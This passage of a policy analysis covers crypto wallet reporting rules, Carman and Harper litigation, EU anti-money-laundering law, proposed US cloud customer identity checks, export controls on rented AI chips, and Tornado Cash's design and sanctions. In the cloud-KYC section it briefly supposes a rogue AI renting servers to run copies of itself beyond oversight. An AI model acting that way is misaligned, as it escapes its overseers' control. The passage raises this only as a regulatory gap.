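The agenda gives no reason. The opponents clearly gained enough time for a new administration to take over, but it is less clear that they persuaded anyone. The Biden administration did not generally object to tracking cryptocurrency. In October 2023, FinCEN proposed extra records and reports on transactions involving mixers. The Treasury Department also planned a second proposal on the meaning of "money", to ensure that existing rules on wire transfers covered cryptocurrency. The first version, from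 October 2020, would have cut the threshold for some of the records required by those rules from $3,000 to $250.

In December 2022 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Roger Marshall introduced a bill that would have ordered FinCEN to finish the wallet rule. The bill would have settled any doubt about FinCEN's authority, much as the Patriot Act did for bank identification in 2001, but it did not pass.

### Carman v. Yellen and the tax code

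Section 6050I of the tax code requires anyone who receives more than $10,000 in cash in the course of business to report it to the government. The 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act changed the definition of cash to include digital assets. The rule applies even when no exchange or bank is involved. If a consultant receives $15,000 in bitcoin from a client's self-hosted wallet, the consultant must get the client's name, address and taxpayer number, check the client's identity, for example with a passport, and file a report within fifteen days. Willfully failing to do so is a felony.

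Coin Center sued in June 2022 with Dan Carman, a Kentucky lawyer who uses Bitcoin, and a Bitcoin miner named Raymond Walsh and his company. They made five constitutional claims:

- The reports are a search without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.
- They expose donors and members, in violation of the First Amendment freedom of association.
- The law is too vague. A miner, for instance, receives new coins from the network automatically and cannot name the person who paid him.
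- Congress has no power to create such a surveillance program under its authority to tax or to regulate commerce.
- The reports force people to incriminate themselves. The plaintiffs admitted that the Supreme Court had rejected this kind of argument, and raised it to preserve it for later.

A federal district court dismissed the whole case in July 2023, mostly because the plaintiffs had sued before the law took effect. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly reversed that decision on August 9, 2024. Judge Moore, writing for the panel, held that the court could hear the claims about searches, association and the powers of Congress. The panel found the vagueness and self-incrimination claims premature. The vagueness claim relied on complicated transactions that the plaintiffs might never make and on terms that the Treasury might still clarify.

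The Sixth Circuit's ruling makes it easier to challenge a reporting law early. Opponents who object to the report itself do not have to wait for enforcement, but those who object to unclear wording probably do. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional and sent the case back to the district court. Coin Center's *Two victories in our fight against unconstitutional financial surveillance* called the result incremental. In the meantime, the IRS had announced that businesses did not have to count digital assets toward the $10,000 threshold until it published final regulations.

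The plaintiffs have one advantage over Mitch Miller, whose bank gave the Treasury copies of his checks. The third-party doctrine is harder to apply to a business that the law compels to report its own receipts directly to the government. But another federal appeals court rejected lawyers' challenge to the cash version of section 6050I in *United States v. Goldberger & Dubin* (1991), so Carman and Coin Center have to show that the use of a public blockchain makes their case materially different. The association claim looks more promising for Coin Center, which takes large donations, than for an ordinary business.

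### Carpenter, and why it did not help Harper

Opponents of financial reporting had hoped that *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) would weaken the third-party doctrine. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores. Without a warrant based on probable cause, it obtained 127 days of phone company records showing which cell towers his phone had connected to. The records gave 12,898 locations, some close to the robberies. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in the 1970s, Carpenter had no privacy in records that belonged to the phone companies.

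The Supreme Court ruled for Carpenter by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that location records give a nearly complete account of a person's movements. He added that people do not really share them voluntarily, because a phone produces them whenever it is on and it is hard to live without one. The government therefore generally needs a warrant to get these records. But Roberts called the decision narrow and said that it did not disturb *Miller*.

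In its comments on the wallet rule, the EFF cited *Carpenter* and earlier cases on GPS trackers and cell phone searches as evidence that the Court was growing skeptical of the third-party doctrine. The comparison with a blockchain is fair, because a full payment history can reveal as much as a list of locations and officials can collect it as cheaply.

In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that a Bitcoin user had no privacy interest in the public blockchain or in an exchange's records, which it compared to a bank's. Federal agents had studied the blockchain to find payments to a website that sold images of child abuse, then subpoenaed the exchange for the name of a customer who had paid. The court added that Bitcoin users who wanted more privacy could avoid exchanges. That remark could help opponents of a future wallet rule. If the government required identification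 for self-hosted wallets too, a court could no longer say that people who used an exchange had chosen to give up their privacy.

James Harper, a privacy scholar, opened an account at Coinbase in 2013. In 2016 the IRS demanded three years of records on all of Coinbase's American customers, without naming a suspect. It had good reason to investigate, because only 800 to 900 taxpayers a year had reported gains or losses that appeared to involve bitcoin, while Coinbase had millions of customers. After a court fight, a judge narrowed the demand in 2017 to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year, which still covered more than 14,000 accounts. In 2019 the IRS wrote to Harper that he might not have reported his transactions properly. Harper said he had paid what he owed, and sued the IRS in 2020 with the help of the New Civil Liberties Alliance.

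The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled against Harper in September 2024. It held that *Miller* covered Coinbase's records of his account. The court found them different from the location records in *Carpenter* because they showed his financial dealings with one company rather than everywhere he had been. It also rejected his argument that the records were his property, holding that they belonged to Coinbase. Coinbase then filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined on June 30, 2025, in *Harper v. O'Donnell*.

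A refusal of this kind sets no precedent, and the Court may return to the question. But for now the government can get an exchange's records on thousands of people without a warrant or any evidence against each person. Customers who have to identify themselves to an exchange have little constitutional protection if it later gives their records to the IRS.

### The European Union's stricter rules

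European privacy groups did worse than American ones on cryptocurrency, despite more favorable law, because the European Parliament and the member states agreed on legislation. European law has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data even when a company holds it, and in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of company owners to the general public.

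The first law, a 2023 regulation on transfers of funds, has applied since December 30, 2024. For every transfer, whatever its size, a cryptocurrency company must collect the names of the sender and recipient, account details, and further information about the sender, and pass all of this to the company at the other end. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet that she describes as her own, the company must check that she controls it, for example by asking her to sign a message with the wallet's key.

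The second law, the 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, applies from July 10, 2027. It will forbid banks and cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts and from offering accounts that hide transactions, including through "anonymity-enhancing coins" such as Monero, which conceal the sender, recipient and amount. Europeans will still be able to hold Monero in their own wallets, but it will be harder to buy or sell.

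Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer who represented the Pirate Party in the European Parliament, was among the most persistent opponents. He wanted people to be able to pay anonymously, in cash or cryptocurrency, and argued that a ban would do little against crime while depriving innocent people of financial freedom. He lost on the main point, but the final laws were milder than some of the drafts. In March 2022, two parliamentary committees had voted to make companies verify the identity of whoever was behind a self-hosted wallet. FinCEN had proposed a similar rule that would make companies record it. The committees also wanted companies to automatically inform the authorities about customers who received €1,000 or more from such wallets. The final regulation left out this reporting requirement, and required companies to verify control of a wallet only when it belonged to their own customer.

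Parliament also dropped its proposal to stop merchants from accepting more than €1,000 in cryptocurrency from unidentified customers. Neither law covers direct transfers between two private people, and the ban on anonymous accounts does not apply to firms that supply wallet software but have no control over the funds.

Europe chose to identify everyone who uses a regulated company but to impose no identity requirement on the wallets themselves. Other governments could plausibly copy this compromise, which shows that a privacy-friendly constitution may help little once a legislature has acted. It would do little to stop someone from avoiding identification by earning cryptocurrency directly and spending it with sellers who don't ask who they are.

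### Stablecoins, tax brokers and digital identity since 2024

American policy has become friendlier to self-hosted wallets. The 2021 infrastructure law also required cryptocurrency "brokers" to report their customers' sales to the IRS, and the first draft of the tax form listed "unhosted wallet provider" as a type of broker. Coin Center objected that a company that only writes wallet software does not know who its users are. The IRS removed the term from its next draft. Coin Center announced the change together with its win in the Sixth Circuit.

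In December 2024 the IRS issued a final rule that treated some decentralized finance websites as brokers. The DeFi Education Fund and two other groups sued at once, but Congress repealed the rule before the case was decided. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent regulations, and Trump signed the repeal on April 10, 2025. The IRS may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it, so the repeal is a more lasting victory than the withdrawal of the wallet proposal, which FinCEN could legally reissue at any time.

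Trump had also signed an executive order in January 2025 that made it federal policy to protect people's ability to hold their own cryptocurrency. A later president could revoke it. In July he signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar). The law restricts who may issue and sell stablecoins, but exempts direct transfers between individuals and transactions through software that people use to hold their own funds.

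The same law treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN and OFAC proposed joint rules in April 2026 to carry this out (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto Policy Tracker*). The law also requires issuers to be technically able to freeze their coins when they receive a lawful order. A person can therefore keep stablecoins in a self-hosted wallet without showing identification, but the issuer can still make them worthless by freezing them. This is a large exception to the usual view that nobody else can block the use of money in a self-hosted wallet.

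The GENIUS Act also required the Treasury to ask the public about new ways to detect crime involving digital assets. The Treasury published its request on August 18, 2025, and took comments until October 17. It asked about artificial intelligence, blockchain monitoring and digital identity. One suggestion was that a decentralized finance service could build an identity check into its smart contract. A user would get a digital credential from a government or company, and the contract would check for it before carrying out the transaction.

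This would close the gap that FinCEN tried to close in 2020, because it would check identity even where no company exists to do so. It could also be more private than the 2020 proposal, because a user could give a service a zero-knowledge proof that a trusted body had identified her and that she was not under sanctions, without revealing her name. Jiang proposes a related system in which small transactions stay anonymous and larger ones require a verified identity. Coinbase was among the companies that responded favorably, and it urged the Treasury to recognize such proofs as a way to comply with the rules.

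Civil-liberties groups find the idea harder to accept. In its 2020 comments, the EFF defended self-hosted wallets because they let people and computer systems hold money "without relying on institutions". However little a credential reveals, an institution has to issue it and could refuse or revoke it. Anyone can also copy an open-source program, remove the identity check and run the new version, so the check would mainly bind people willing to use the official one. The Treasury was only asking questions, and its request imposed no duty on anyone.

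### What financial reporting achieves and costs

The case for any of these rules depends on whether the reports are useful. In the 2023 fiscal year, American businesses filed about 20.8 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports. The best evidence on how the reports are used comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

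In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, published in 2020, about 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. The IRS's criminal investigators said that in recent years, about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution had a main suspect who appeared in at least one report. These figures support the government's claim that investigators value the database, but they don't show that the reports started the cases or that the cases would have failed without them. A drug dealer who handles a lot of cash is likely to appear in the reports whether or not prosecutors need them to convict him.

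In December 2024 the GAO found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold for these reports has not changed since the 1970s, and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. The GAO calculated that the higher threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 and found that the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of the suspicious activity reports it filed. Banks do not always know when an investigator has read a report, so this figure probably understates how often investigators use them.

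Most reports therefore go unread, but they may still be useful. An investigator cannot know in advance which of 20 million reports will matter, and an old one may become valuable if its subject later commits a crime. The privacy objection is that the database also holds information about everyone named in the reports that are never read.

A 2020 GAO study of 11 banks found that they spent between about 0.4% and 4.8% of their operating expenses on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, and that the burden tended to be heavier for small banks. The 19 banks in the industry survey together spent about $2.4 billion a year. Ronald Pol, a researcher whom Jiang cites among the critics, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy worldwide recovers less than 0.1% of criminal funds and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. That is a poor return if the purpose is to seize money, but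 Pol's ratio doesn't measure whether the policy deters crime or produces evidence for trials.

FinCEN has accepted part of the criticism. In the Federal Register notice of its April 2026 proposal, it promised to "fundamentally reform" the anti-money-laundering programs that financial institutions must run, but it did not propose to abandon reporting.

These figures don't measure how well reports on self-hosted wallets would work, because FinCEN never collected such reports. They might be more useful than cash reports, which each describe one deposit, because a transaction hash can lead an investigator to a whole series of payments and to the other wallets involved. The EFF objected to the proposal because the reports could expose this additional information.

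## Identity checks for cloud customers, 2021 to 2026

On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered identity checks for customers renting computers, similar to those FinCEN had proposed for wallets about a month earlier. The Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule and appears never to have finished it. Business groups led the visible opposition, and it is unclear whether the main civil-liberties groups took part. Since 2025 the government has concentrated on stopping Chinese companies from renting American AI chips. It has mostly used export-control law, which gives opponents fewer chances to comment or sue.

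### Two executive orders and twenty-one comments

Trump aimed Executive Order 13984 at foreign hackers who rent American servers. *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) explains that he acted under a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Trump directed the Commerce Department to write identification and record-keeping rules for IaaS providers with foreign customers.

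The proposed rule that eventually followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains the problem. A hacker can rent a server in Virginia, use it to break into a company, and move to another server before investigators serve legal papers on the first provider. Some hackers rent from foreign resellers, who buy capacity from American providers and may keep no record of who uses it.

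The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations. Instead, the department published a list of questions on September 24, 2021, and received 21 comments. Few of the commenters seem to have objected to identification itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that they generally supported verifying all prospective customers, foreign or not. Most worried about the cost, and some thought that competent hackers would get past any check. Providers had no common practice at the time, but they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

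Some commenters wanted to go further than the order. Many asked for rules that would help the police get records from domain registration companies, because this had become harder since the European Union's main privacy law took effect. The Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 that web hosting and domain registration counted as IaaS, according to comments by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars. The rule was written to catch foreign hackers, but it could also have helped film studios find out who runs pirate sites.

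Under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, cloud providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose the reporting requirement, and the department published a single rule for this order and the earlier one on January 29, 2024, close to the deadline. It took comments for three months, so opponents could not repeat their complaint about the wallet rule, that the process was rushed.

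### How the 2024 rule would have worked

The rule would have applied to every American person or company that offered IaaS, including resellers of other companies' servers, but not to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. It defined IaaS as any basic computing resource on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". This definition covered both small virtual servers and whole machines rented to one customer, and it included free trials. The bureau said the definition also covered proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors.

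The bureau did not know how many companies this involved. Its estimates ranged from 25 to 1,837. The higher figure included every American telecommunications reseller, although the bureau thought most of them did not sell cloud services.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. From everyone who applied for an account, it would have had to collect at least:

- a name and address
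- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or manage the account.

A corporate customer would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25%. If the customer or a beneficial owner was foreign, the provider would have had to verify their identity to much the same standard as a bank. The provider would also have needed a way to help legitimate customers who failed the check.

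The proposal was in some ways milder than the bank rule. The bureau left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers would have kept records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account, compared with five years for banks. But they would have had to certify every year that their programs complied, and to state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

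A provider could have been exempted from the identification program if it ran a good enough program against abuse. It would have had to describe its security practices to the Secretary of Commerce, who could grant the exemption after consulting defense, law enforcement and intelligence officials. The bureau suggested that better activity logs might count toward an exemption. An exempt company could have watched for suspicious behavior instead of collecting names. This is only a partial improvement for privacy, since a provider that watches its servers closely may learn more about customers than it would from a form.

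Under the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, providers would have kept identity records for law enforcement to request, but would have reported AI training to Commerce automatically. Each report would have disclosed the training run and given the foreign customer's name and the same contact and payment details. A provider would have had to report any run it knew of, and the bureau defined knowledge to include awareness that a run was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts.

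Biden's order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bureau planned to set and update the technical conditions through Federal Register notices, which would bind providers without another round of comments.

The Secretary could also have barred or restricted accounts for a particular foreigner, or for customers in a whole country, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Willfully violating it can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties, which do not require intent, can reach several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

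### One American and a small server

If an American rented a $6-a-month server to host her choir's website, the rule would have required the provider to collect her details but not to verify her identity.

The provider has to decide whether a customer is American using only a form the customer filled in. A hacker abroad could enter an Ohio address, pay with a stolen American card and connect through a proxy in Cleveland, and his application would look just like one from a real Ohio resident. Trump's order also counted anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person, along with citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, so neither a foreign passport nor a foreign IP address would have proved that a customer was not a U.S. person.

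If a provider accepts what applicants tell it, the rule identifies only foreigners who say they are foreign, and hackers are the least likely to say so. If the provider verifies their answers, it has to ask American customers for a driver's license too, or check them against a database. ITIF also raised this problem of telling foreigners from Americans. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected large providers to check everyone for fear of the penalties, and small ones to operate under constant legal uncertainty.

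The bureau had noticed this difficulty and asked the public whether the listed details would let providers accurately distinguish foreign customers and, if not, what else to require. It also asked whether providers should delete the details of customers found to be American. Deletion might have eased the privacy problem, but American customers would still have had to prove their identity first.

Once a cloud provider held a customer's details, she would probably have no Fourth Amendment protection for them under *United States v. Miller*. A group such as a choir could hardly show the danger of reprisals that helped the NAACP keep its membership lists private in *NAACP v. Alabama*.

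### What the objectors said

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition filed about forty pages of comments on April 29, 2024, asking Commerce to withdraw the proposal. Most of its members are small and medium-sized companies, for which a compliance department is a serious expense.

The coalition objected first to the definition of IaaS. The definition could arguably cover blogging platforms, since bloggers store their own material on them, as well as email and file storage services. The bureau added to the problem by naming proxy services in its commentary. If those included virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt people's traffic to hide it from outsiders, customers would have had to give a name and address to get one. The coalition argued that the commentary contradicted the bureau's own definition, because VPN customers cannot run their own software on the company's servers. This was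 a good criticism, but the bureau could have met it with a better definition.

The dispute over cost is harder to settle. The bureau assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. At the high end, all providers together would have spent about $71.5 million a year on this step. The estimated number of accounts makes sense only if providers don't have to check their American customers. At the bureau's rate, a single company that checked a million sign-ups a year would spend $39 million.

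The coalition cited a survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to complete it. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking the accountant in Ohio. People open ordinary bank accounts in far less than a month, so the survey presumably covered much more complicated customers. Checking someone who rents a small server would probably have cost closer to the bureau's estimate, but many more customers would have needed checks.

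The coalition's strongest evidence came from a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security. In September 2023 the committee concluded that identity checks under Trump's order would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might cause friction with allies. The finding is weaker because the committee consists largely of executives from technology and telecommunications companies, and because it was considering a scheme that collected national identification information, a requirement Commerce later dropped. But a check without an identification number is presumably easier to fool, so dropping the requirement may have made the rule cheaper without making it more effective.

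The coalition added several legal objections that could have supported a lawsuit. It argued that the rule would be arbitrary because Commerce had no reliable data on which services hackers used or how much harm identification would prevent. It also argued that Commerce could not change the AI thresholds without taking public comment, and it doubted that the 1977 law allowed Commerce to regulate the transmission of information or dealings entirely between Americans.

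This last argument could have done the most damage. The law covers transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and no such interest exists when an Ohio accountant rents from a Virginia company. Commerce could have replied that it asked for her details only to identify foreign customers. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law, so a judge might not have found that convincing. But Congress could have fixed the problem by passing a statute.

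Other business groups opposed the proposal, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google. Large cloud companies had mixed incentives, since they stood to lose foreign customers but could afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors. ITIF was more concerned with stolen documents and purchased accounts. Other critics included the Consumer Choice Center, which campaigns against regulation in the name of consumers, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank known for its work against ransomware.

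It is unclear whether the EFF, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology or EPIC filed comments. None of them seems to have run a public campaign like the one against the wallet rule, although the cloud rule would have affected anonymous publishing more directly. Trade associations made the privacy case instead. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned against making everyone "get a license to use the Internet".

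The cloud rule therefore provides little evidence of how strongly civil-liberties groups would resist identity checks for customers who rent computing power. The groups may have been busy with other issues, or may have trusted the industry to defeat the rule. A rule presented as a measure against foreign hackers may also have attracted less notice than one about Americans' money. Civil-liberties groups could rely less on the industry as an ally if a future rule exempted most of the trade groups' customers.

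### The case for checking some customers

Limiting identity checks to fewer people can avoid many of these problems. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, has favored checks on business customers. A company has a weaker claim to anonymity than a private person, because it usually has to register with a government and pay taxes under its own name. Checking a company also costs little compared with what it spends.

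Congress has already accepted this reasoning for online shopping. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces such as Amazon to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year. A cloud rule of this kind would exempt the accountant in Ohio, but it would also exempt a hacker who claimed to be renting for himself. Supporters would need a way to tell when a supposed hobbyist was running a business, probably from how much he spent.

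In a 2023 paper on know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute providers, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers identify customers whose computing power exceeds a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would set the threshold high enough to leave most developers alone and adjust it as technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time, while a chip sold abroad is hard to take back.

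The threshold in Biden's order gives an idea of the burden. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when he signed it, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the format then usual for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run at the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or 10,000 chips running for about nine and a half months. Very few customers rent on that scale, and they negotiate contracts with the provider's sales staff and lawyers, who already know who they are. Even if each check cost $4,500, the top of the range in the bank survey, a hundred of them would cost $450,000. A rule covering every account could cost one large provider a hundred times as much.

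A high threshold also answers most of the civil-liberties objections. Publishing anonymously does not require 10,000 AI chips, and a few hundred corporate records would be a much less attractive target for thieves than millions of driver's licenses. But a government could lower the threshold later, and the provider would have to measure what customers did with their machines, which might mean monitoring them.

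Privacy groups would most easily accept a threshold suited to frontier training, but it would miss a rogue AI, which is the threat that might prompt a new law. The 2024 rule defined training as a process by which a model learns from data, and a model that rents servers to run copies of itself need not train anything. A single server with eight AI chips can run many capable models. To catch such a customer, the government would need a threshold thousands of times lower, or a rule for every account, and either would bring back the problem of the accountant in Ohio.

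### Why the rule stalled

Commerce received the last comments on April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office on January 20, 2025. That day, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI training reports and the checks by foreign resellers.

Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued, appears to remain in force. Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025) summarizes his June 2025 cybersecurity order, which amended two other orders, one from Obama and one from Biden. Commerce does not seem to have published a final cloud rule or a formal withdrawal by December 2026. If so, a president who wanted identity checks for foreign cloud customers could restart the process without Congress, although Commerce would probably have to take comments again after so long.

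The change of government explains the loss of the AI reports, but not why the Biden administration failed to finish the identification program or why Trump did not revive a plan he had started. Opposition probably contributed to both. The objections about scope and legal authority would have taken months to fix, and the bureau's long list of questions suggests that it had not settled the basic design. But no official has given opposition as the reason, and the bureau had other priorities, including the AI Diffusion Rule, another large regulation, which it finished in January 2025 and which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world.

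Most likely, opposition and defects in the rule itself delayed it until the election, and the new administration then removed part of it and neglected the rest. The opponents won no court ruling and got no promise that Commerce would not try again.

### Export controls on rented chips

The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into tiers and capped chip sales to most of them, with higher caps for providers that met strict security and reporting standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

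American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in another country. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no export control would restrict IaaS once the rescission was official. However, Kharon reported that the Commerce Department had warned in May 2025 that cloud services for Chinese companies' AI models might need a license if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

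The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, introduced in April 2025, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items much as it regulates shipments. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), arguing that foreign adversaries should not be able to use through the cloud what they are not allowed to buy.

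The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, after less than 14 minutes of debate. Republicans cast all the votes against it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and does not appear to have become law since.

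The bill itself does not require anyone to show identification. But Commerce could enforce a limit on foreign customers only if providers knew who their customers were, so regulations under the bill might raise the same problem as the 2024 rule. The House vote suggests that few members saw the bill as a privacy question.

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced a second, milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting avoids the burden of a mandate, but providers could still report customers who have done nothing wrong, and those customers would not know.

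The Commerce Department acted before Congress, putting an interim final rule into effect on November 19, 2026, before taking comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in those countries. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

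The threshold is much lower than the one in Biden's order, although the two measure different things. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the license requirement begins when a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to such companies. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Chinese companies' shopping and social media apps can still use the chips to recommend products and posts. A data center that already exceeded the limit must get a license within 90 days to continue.

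This measure is the closest the United States has come to know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power. It puts the burden on commercial data centers abroad and depends on where a company has its headquarters, so ordinary cloud customers in the United States will not notice it. But to add up the computing power they rent to Chinese-owned companies, data centers must also ask their other corporate customers who owns them. Like the 2024 proposal, the measure therefore requires checking many customers to find a few, though on a smaller scale and with customers who are less likely to object.

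Congress has exempted export-control rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's public-comment requirements and from its provisions for court review. Commerce is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, but data centers have to obey it in the meantime. Someone could still bring a constitutional challenge, as Daniel Bernstein did against the export rules on encryption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's 2024 arguments about missing evidence and unexamined costs would be much harder to take to court.

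In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". Neither he nor Commerce presented it as protection against AI systems that rent computers for themselves. No bill introduced between July and early December 2026 appears to require American providers to identify everyone who rents AI chips.

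## Sanctions on cryptocurrency mixers, 2022 to 2025

Sanctions, like the 2026 rule on rented chips, can take effect before anyone can comment. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides who paid whom on the Ethereum blockchain. Six users persuaded a federal appeals court in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its powers, and by July 2025 the sanctions and both lawsuits over them had ended. The ruling is the clearest court victory that opponents of financial surveillance have won in a cryptocurrency case, but the judges based it on the meaning of "property" in a 1977 statute and did not rule on privacy or free speech.

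### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

The first mixers were businesses. Customers sent them coins and got back other customers' coins, minus a fee. Customers had to trust the operator not to steal the money or keep a list of names. Tornado Cash, which a group of developers launched in 2019, mixes coins using smart contracts and has no operator.

Each of the main contracts, known as pools, takes deposits of one fixed size. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal judge Don Willett (2024) gave the example of a pool for deposits of 100 ether, Ethereum's currency. The deposits have to be equal because anyone could match a deposit of an unusual amount, such as 73.4 ether, to a withdrawal of the same amount.

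When a user makes a deposit, her software creates a secret number and gives the pool a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. Days or months later, she asks the pool to pay 100 ether to a new address. She includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. Each secret also produces a serial number that the pool accepts only once, so she cannot withdraw the same deposit twice.

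The blockchain still shows every deposit and withdrawal, but not which withdrawal goes with which deposit. If five people have each deposited 100 ether and one of them withdraws, an observer with no other information has a one-in-five chance of picking the right person. With n depositors the chance is 1/n, so a lone depositor has no privacy. Each deposit makes the others harder to trace, so a dissident who deposits her savings helps to hide stolen money whether or not she wants to, and the thieves' deposits help to hide hers.

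A withdrawal also has a network fee, and a user who pays it from her old address may reveal that the withdrawal is hers. Third parties called relayers will pay the fee in return for a share of the withdrawal. Relayers mattered in court because part of their income could go to people who helped govern Tornado Cash.

At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in what they called a trusted setup ceremony, which had more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable, so nobody can alter, pause or delete them, and they will run for as long as Ethereum does.

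People who hold a token called TORN can still change other parts of the system, including the registry of relayers, by voting through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). But they cannot vote to close a pool or turn away a customer. A KYC rule would have no effect on the pools, because there is no business to check customers' identities and nobody can add such a check to the code.

### OFAC's reasons and what it prohibited

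OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the U.S. Treasury Department alleged that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million that North Korea's Lazarus Group stole in the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time. According to Security Affairs' *US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash*, OFAC also cited more than $96 million from a June 2022 theft at Harmony Bridge and at least $7.8 million from a theft at Nomad. Both services move coins between blockchains.

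The three thefts add up to about $559 million, or 8% of the $7 billion. The $7 billion seems to cover everything that had passed through the pools, including money with no known link to crime. The tracing firm Elliptic connected about $1.5 billion of it, or about a fifth, to criminals, and EFF put the allegedly illegal share of uses at about a third. Most of the activity was probably lawful, but even a fifth is far above the 1% estimated for cryptocurrency as a whole, an industry figure that FinCEN had cited in 2020.

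The government also had a strong national security argument. According to figures in Willett's opinion, North Korea sent more than 65% of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21% in 2019, and it uses the proceeds to pay for nuclear weapons and missiles.

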